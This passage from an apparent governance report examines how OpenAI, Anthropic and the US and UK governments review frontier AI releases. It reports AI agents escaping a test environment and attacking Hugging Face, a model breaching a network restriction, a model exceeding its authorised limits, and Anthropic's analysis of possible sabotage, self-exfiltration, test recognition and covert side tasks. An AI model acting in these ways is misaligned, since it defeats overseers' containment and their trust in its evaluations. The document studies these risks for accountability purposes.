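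| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Written to meet California and EU requirements |
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Before release | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk | OpenAI must find the remaining risk acceptable and document why |
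| What OpenAI reports | Results and reasons for major releases | A safety report for each covered model, serious incidents that the law makes reportable, and material changes to the framework within 30 days |

The legal document therefore covers much smaller disasters. But OpenAI still judges for itself whether a risk is acceptable, and it refers readers to the appendix of the voluntary framework for details of who approves a release. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

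OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. That boundary matters because of a dispute three months earlier, in February, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first to reach High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the launch broke OpenAI's own safety commitments and that California law had made them binding. Having two documents lets OpenAI argue that a promise found only in the voluntary one is not a legal duty under SB 53. But a company may still be liable under consumer protection law for breaking its public commitments, and California has since tried that approach.

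### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on users of its Bing search engine in India. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that the test had bypassed the board. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of their findings, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and the users did not know which model they were using.

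The two journalists drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Their account appeared more than three years after the test, when GPT-4 was an old model and it was too late to help the people in India who had tried it without knowing.

Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but did not specify which ones. Microsoft's reasons for proceeding are unclear. Some details could be wrong, since they came from former insiders and leaked papers, and people who fall out with a company do not always remember it fairly.

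If the account is broadly right, the board had a weakness that better reviewers would not have fixed. Microsoft had the model and could give users access to it, so the board's review depended on Microsoft choosing to comply. And because the board did not announce its decisions, outsiders could not tell an approved test from one that had bypassed review.

The two companies could easily have published a list of the models and tests that the board had cleared, with dates and without any test results. Anyone who spotted an unfamiliar model in Bing could then have checked whether it was on the list.

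### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for the restructuring. After a year-and-a-half investigation, California secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets serve their purpose, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

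The most important condition for release decisions concerns the Safety and Security Committee. This committee of the non-profit's board owes its duty only to the mission, so it need not weigh investors' returns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes the committee's task as "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" that the whole group follows in developing and deploying models. It adds that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

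That is much more than the Preparedness Framework gives the committee, and on paper it is the strongest check in OpenAI's system. Still, the campaign's "supposedly" is fair, because the committee can stop a release only if it hears about the problem in time, and outsiders who never learn what was brought to the committee cannot tell whether it chose not to intervene or overlooked a problem.

A coalition that wants the terms reopened has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether the foundation's governance provides independent oversight, now that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. The Economic Security Project published the request.

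The committee's first big test came from training rather than a release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised to present its completed review of the incident to the committee and the advisory group.

### One model released, one held back

In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity under its framework. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the possibility that Astra was Critical as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

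OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra-related research jobs were also to stay paused until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it had classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that designation. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The US government had also reviewed the model.

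OpenAI published the threshold, its conclusion that Astra had crossed it and an account of the safeguards. Outsiders can test the safeguards by trying to get the released model to help with an attack. They cannot easily test whether Astra crossed the threshold, because that requires a version without the safeguards, and OpenAI chooses who gets one. OpenAI's conclusion is still fairly believable. Crootof worried in 2019 that developers might exaggerate a danger for their own benefit, but this conclusion brought OpenAI delays and extra costs as well as publicity.

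It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept to its own rules. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August that the rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version before Astra came out. Its promise to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards is vaguer. OpenAI paused part of the work and then described its safeguards on its website, which may be enough to meet that promise. The framework does not specify who decides whether it is enough, so in practice OpenAI decides.

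The public knows much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI acknowledged holding the model back and said it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

The specific reason came from the press, and OpenAI's own explanation would fit almost any delay. To check the decision, an outsider would need to know how often the model exceeded its authority, in what kind of test, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish any of this, because in it the company promises reasons only for models that it deploys. As the worked example illustrated, decisions to withhold models would show whether the reviewers are too strict or too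 lax.

It is also unclear who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In the same November post, OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. But it said only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so a release decision could be made without either of them seeing it.

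### Since October

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that study AI models (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), whose staff will work with its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access may include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

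Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most informative. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

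That last clause is clever because it makes a refusal visible even when the information stays secret. OpenAI could adopt the same rule for its own advisory group.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the "employee-level access" that Altman had pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more people, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story. The first assessments concern training and internal use, so the four will not directly review release decisions.

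California sued OpenAI on the same day. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely.

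No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July. Even so, the case brings OpenAI's promises before a forum in Bovens's full sense, which they had lacked, although a court judges long after the decision.

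OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become. Under the proposal, from Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits. They would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

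### How far to trust an internal review

The best argument for internal review is access. OpenAI's reviewers can test a model at any point in its training, with its safeguards off, and question the people who built it. The four outside organisations have had to negotiate for each of these kinds of access. Insiders can also act faster than any regulator. When a model in training got past a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

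But access helps only if someone monitors the model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. California alleges that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

The argument from expertise is somewhat weak because the people who know a model best have usually spent months trying to make it succeed. They may be honest and still give it the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI's structure adds to the problem, since the leadership that wants products to sell also decides whether to reappoint advisory group members. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into a single week. It suggested that either the company was reckless or its managers did not believe the dangers were real. Neither explanation is reassuring, and outsiders could not tell which was correct.

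The conflict of interest also affects which models get a full review. The framework applies only to releases that might plausibly reach a new threshold. CyberScoop noted this limit in 2025, when security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1. The advisory group decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases.

Competition could also put pressure on OpenAI's safeguards, which it reserved the right to relax if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, and the announcement at least would let outsiders know when OpenAI used the exception.

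GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI's internal process can block a release. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up the planned release in a fiercely competitive market. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, and selling one two months after the Hugging Face disclosure would have invited more lawsuits, so safety and commercial interest probably favored the same decision. A harder case would be a model that customers want, that works as advertised and that the advisory group thinks is too dangerous to release. The public would not necessarily know if OpenAI has ever faced that case.

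## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decides for itself whether to release them, as OpenAI does with its own models. But Anthropic tells the public more about how it weighs the risks, and it has let outsiders read some of the evidence it keeps secret. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has read unredacted versions of several reports and published its opinion of them.

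The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy that took effect on 8 July.

### From draft to decision

Anthropic's experts draft each risk report. They consider whether the company's models could sabotage the work people give them, automate research so thoroughly that progress becomes hard to control, or help people make chemical or biological weapons. Colleagues then look for weak reasoning and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

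Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send the report and their decision to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the board and whose members hold no shares in the company.

The Trust therefore usually learns of a decision after Amodei has made it. But the board and the Trust must both approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. This extra check is sensible, because almost any developer could use that argument to excuse almost any model.

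The Trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. The Trust gained both powers on 29 April 2026. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly and consult it about changes to the policy, but the board approves the changes. The policy gives the Trust no power to stop an ordinary release, so its strongest influence is probably through the directors it elects.

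Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model. Each report covers the models Anthropic had on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the following week may not be covered until the next report, months later. If the new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks.

### When an outsider must read the whole report

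Anthropic may redact a report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting intellectual property or public safety, and preserving someone's privacy. It must disclose each redaction and tries to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, whereas before July everyone with ordinary clearance did.

An outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader of the public version could not judge whether its conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions meet this test.

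A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It could do so by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation. If improvements in computing power and efficiency normally combine to give a ninefold gain each year, this would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the requirement as a very high bar.

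The way Anthropic crossed the threshold in November makes the rule hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an investor filing in which the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But unless the Trust requests an outside review, the duty to get one depends on a report covering a highly capable model, and it is unclear whether that duty applies when the company has met the threshold but none of its released models has. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation.

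Even a compulsory review would come too late to block a decision. The reviewer receives the report after Amodei and the officer have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to get outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made the much simpler promise that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, it would have to stop.

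Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

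Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who accuses Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is under control. Amodei answered with a list of costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

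Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company achieves little if a rival is two months behind. But the old pledge was most valuable in the situation that led Anthropic to drop it, when the company would have lost its position by keeping it. The new promises are also harder for outsiders to enforce because they depend on how far ahead Anthropic is and how safe its rivals are. The company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell.

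Anthropic has nonetheless slowed down since. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up time against its competitors without a binding rule, though starting in November as planned would not have broken any promise.

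### METR reads the Opus 4.6 report

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, when the company wrote a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report shows in more detail what an outside reader can contribute.

Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 might, without anyone telling it to, do something that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered eight ways this could happen. For example, the model might quietly do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

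METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. It published separate reviews of the two versions on 12 March and recommended that readers use the review of the February version (METR, 2026). If METR had published only the later review, readers could not have told what Anthropic got wrong before an outsider examined the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the non-public information METR received. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public report and a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team, and answered more than two dozen questions.

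METR agreed with the overall conclusion. It fully agreed that the risk was low for five of the eight possibilities and mostly agreed for the other three. But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better. METR expected that models could recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and criticised the company for not studying in depth how this affected the results. METR also knew of clear but not severe misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed. The assessment could also have missed more misbehaviour of this kind, or something worse.

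METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do on its own. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, and METR doubted that this would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR (2026) criticised survey evidence again in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, citing its own research on how badly calibrated such answers are.

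METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use this kind of review to decide on a release, because a reviewer working beforehand would not have that evidence.

### What the private answers changed

METR softened or withdrew some of its objections after corresponding with Anthropic. The company had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR first considered the lack of information on this scan a significant concern, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and Anthropic's staff then did a basic manual review of those. METR withdrew another objection.

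A third answer concerned Anthropic's test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The company had reported a worryingly high score, but it told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the score implied. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

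METR then assessed the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR agreed that these four were sensitive, but considered one to be commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It would have labelled the fifth as protecting operational security as well as public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much about the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

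METR is a non-profit that raises money through donations. The current policy does not specify who pays for a review. It bars the reviewing organisation and the people doing the review from having a financial interest in Anthropic. It also warns against reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A reviewer that earned half its income from AI companies might still qualify, although it would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

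### Trusting the reader

Outside review lets Anthropic show evidence to an expert without showing it to competitors or criminals, and the expert can tell everyone else whether it supports the company's conclusion. The public still can't check the evidence, but it can check whether the expert is competent, has a conflict of interest and has criticised the company before.

Anthropic, however, proposes the reviewer and sets the terms of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of the August report or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. But the review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal report.

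A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because readers may wonder whether an unfavourable review would have been published. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of risk reports are sound, and that a reviewer endorses 95% of sound reports and 30% of flawed ones. A report that one reviewer endorses is then 93% likely to be sound. If the developer can instead try up to three independent reviewers, suppress bad reviews and publish only the first endorsement, an endorsed report is only 86% likely to be sound. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but guaranteeing the reviewer's right to publish removes the doubt.

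By November METR had better terms but faced much heavier redactions. It had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

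Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

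McCandlish may be right about the danger, but the public is much less able to check METR's conclusions than it was in March. The passages Anthropic withheld in March had little effect on those conclusions, whereas the ones it withheld in November contained much of the basis for them. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly support more than one interpretation, so it would be useful to know whether a second organisation with the same access would reach a different conclusion.

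METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The change should not be credited to METR, because Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

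### Evaluators with company laptops

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, which led to the four agreements of November described above. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

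Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A specific investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
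| Intermediate | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Employee-like | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the intermediate level | METR |

METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and has discussed a role for Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

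These terms are better than evaluators had reason to expect, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. METR's November assessment is not a fair test of the new arrangement, because McCandlish said that work was separate from the arrangement and had begun well before it.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell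 sells security services, but his point about the number of reviewers is hard to dispute.

A more basic difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, because they work for a regulator with legal powers. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass the company, but METR would no longer see anything new.

Amodei seems to accept that this isn't enough. In his November essay he proposed that the law require embedded evaluators at the leading AI companies and tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Mathur reports that regulators would be able to block both commercial releases and internal use. An evaluator's findings could then lead directly to a model being blocked, which none of Anthropic's outside reviewers can bring about today.

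### Project Glasswing and the choice of users

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to a limited group, mainly large technology companies and organisations that look after important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, whereas the US government imposed the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June.

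Anthropic also chose the members. Its scaling policy has no criteria for selecting users in a restricted release, and gives organisations no way to appeal if the company leaves them out. The closest thing to a check is the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. METR's review of the February Risk Report provided no check either, because neither the report nor the review covered Mythos Preview.

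There is a good case for starting with a small group. Even with structured access, Anthropic can watch a few members more closely than it could watch the general public. When a member repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to the model.

But the benefit is uneven. A hospital that runs its own old software gets no help when somebody else's is repaired, and a small security company has to compete with larger ones that received the tool early. Without published criteria, an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic chose a member because its software matters to millions of people or because it is a valuable customer. Outsiders face the same uncertainty about the "trusted partners" who get early access under the unpublished federal framework.

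The board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 would have handled such a choice more openly, at least for researchers. Its case-by-case reviews would have been slow for Glasswing, which aimed to repair software quickly. Anthropic could still have published its selection criteria on the first day without helping an attacker.

Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the decisions that show Anthropic puts safety before profit. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

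## Voluntary testing by the US and UK governments

The American and British governments both have teams that test advanced models before release. The American team, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The British team is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Developers take part voluntarily, and neither team can block a release.

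A government team can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, which an outside evaluator such as METR usually cannot. But a government team also has political superiors, and in 2026 CAISI's superiors repeatedly intervened in its work.

### How a government test works

The developer first signs an agreement with the testers, then gives them access to an unreleased model. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. These serve the same purpose as the version that OpenAI's own staff test, which almost never refuses a request.

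CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It oversees TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several agencies. CAISI's newest agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Testers often try to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI. It has 600 realistic questions that a chemist might ask for good or bad reasons. Scale tried about 30 models on it. They typically got half of the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and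 the benefit low.

Agents are harder to test because they can reach a correct result by a bad method. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of one that books a flight. If testers check only the booking, they may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. They have to check every step, which takes far longer than marking answers.

The testers report their findings to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards, postpone the release or do nothing. The US government has not disclosed what it would do if a model did badly. The agreements, as publicly described, don't appear to guarantee a minimum testing time, so a developer could hand over a model shortly before launch and still say the government had tested it.

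In Bovens's terms, the developer gives an account to people who can question it but can impose hardly any consequences. At most, they could damage its reputation, and only by publishing what they found.

### From two agreements to five

The American body began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. It also worked with the British institute, and NIST lists a test the two ran together before a model's release.

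The Trump administration renamed the body CAISI in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". CAISI's main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer now took part.

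Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. A day earlier, the press had reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review. This timing doesn't show that the companies signed to avoid something stricter, because agreements like these surely take longer than a day to negotiate.

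The public knows which companies signed, which risks CAISI tests for and that some of the testing is classified, but the government did not disclose the detailed terms. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Reuters journalists Rozen, Acharya and Shakil also noted that the details had disappeared. There may be an innocent reason, but the department could have dispelled suspicion by restoring the section.

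By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. There appears to be no official count of how many it published. The published ones are probably a small minority, and include the joint test with the British and evaluations of Chinese models.

It makes sense that Chinese models feature in the published work. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their weights, so CAISI can test those models without permission and has no access to lose by criticising them. Such criticism also meets little opposition in Washington. But an American hospital choosing between OpenAI's and Google's models learns nothing from the published work on Chinese models about how either did in CAISI's tests.

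Even CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have reportedly become less complete. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department about reports that the latest ones no longer included findings on content manipulation.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

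Officials were right to think about conflicts of interest, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models and a former employee might judge them too leniently. But Burns had already dealt with the most obvious conflict by giving up his shares, and CAISI could have kept him out of decisions about his old employer. Many who understand these models best have worked for one of the companies that make them. If the White House accepts such people only when it is on good terms with their former company, developers will reasonably suspect that its treatment of their models also depends on how well they get along with it.

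Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a copy of the Associated Press story discussed earlier. The head of NIST was running the center as acting director.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week before. Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

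The report relied on unnamed sources. In the statement Gizmodo quotes, a White House spokeswoman did not deny the report and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI resume publication. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) also pointed out that the executive order had assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to assess models' cyber capabilities through a classified process. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that publication had not resumed.

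There is therefore strong evidence that the reports stopped. The evidence that Cairncross and others ordered the halt is weaker because it comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, but no official appears to have offered another explanation.

The order came amid concern that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to remove dangerous details from reports, but not to stop publishing them.

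CAISI still publishes some work. In October, it joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that break out of their limits during training or testing. The practices include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before work resumes, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Scale AI published DualChem on 28 October. On 24 November, CAISI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring uplift. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term Trump has ordered agencies to use for AI. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

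The Associated Press exaggerated slightly when it wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI still publishes research on how to test models, but apparently no longer publishes the results for particular models. Its work on methods is useful to developers and other testers, but it is of little help to somebody who wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous.

### What the British published about Astra

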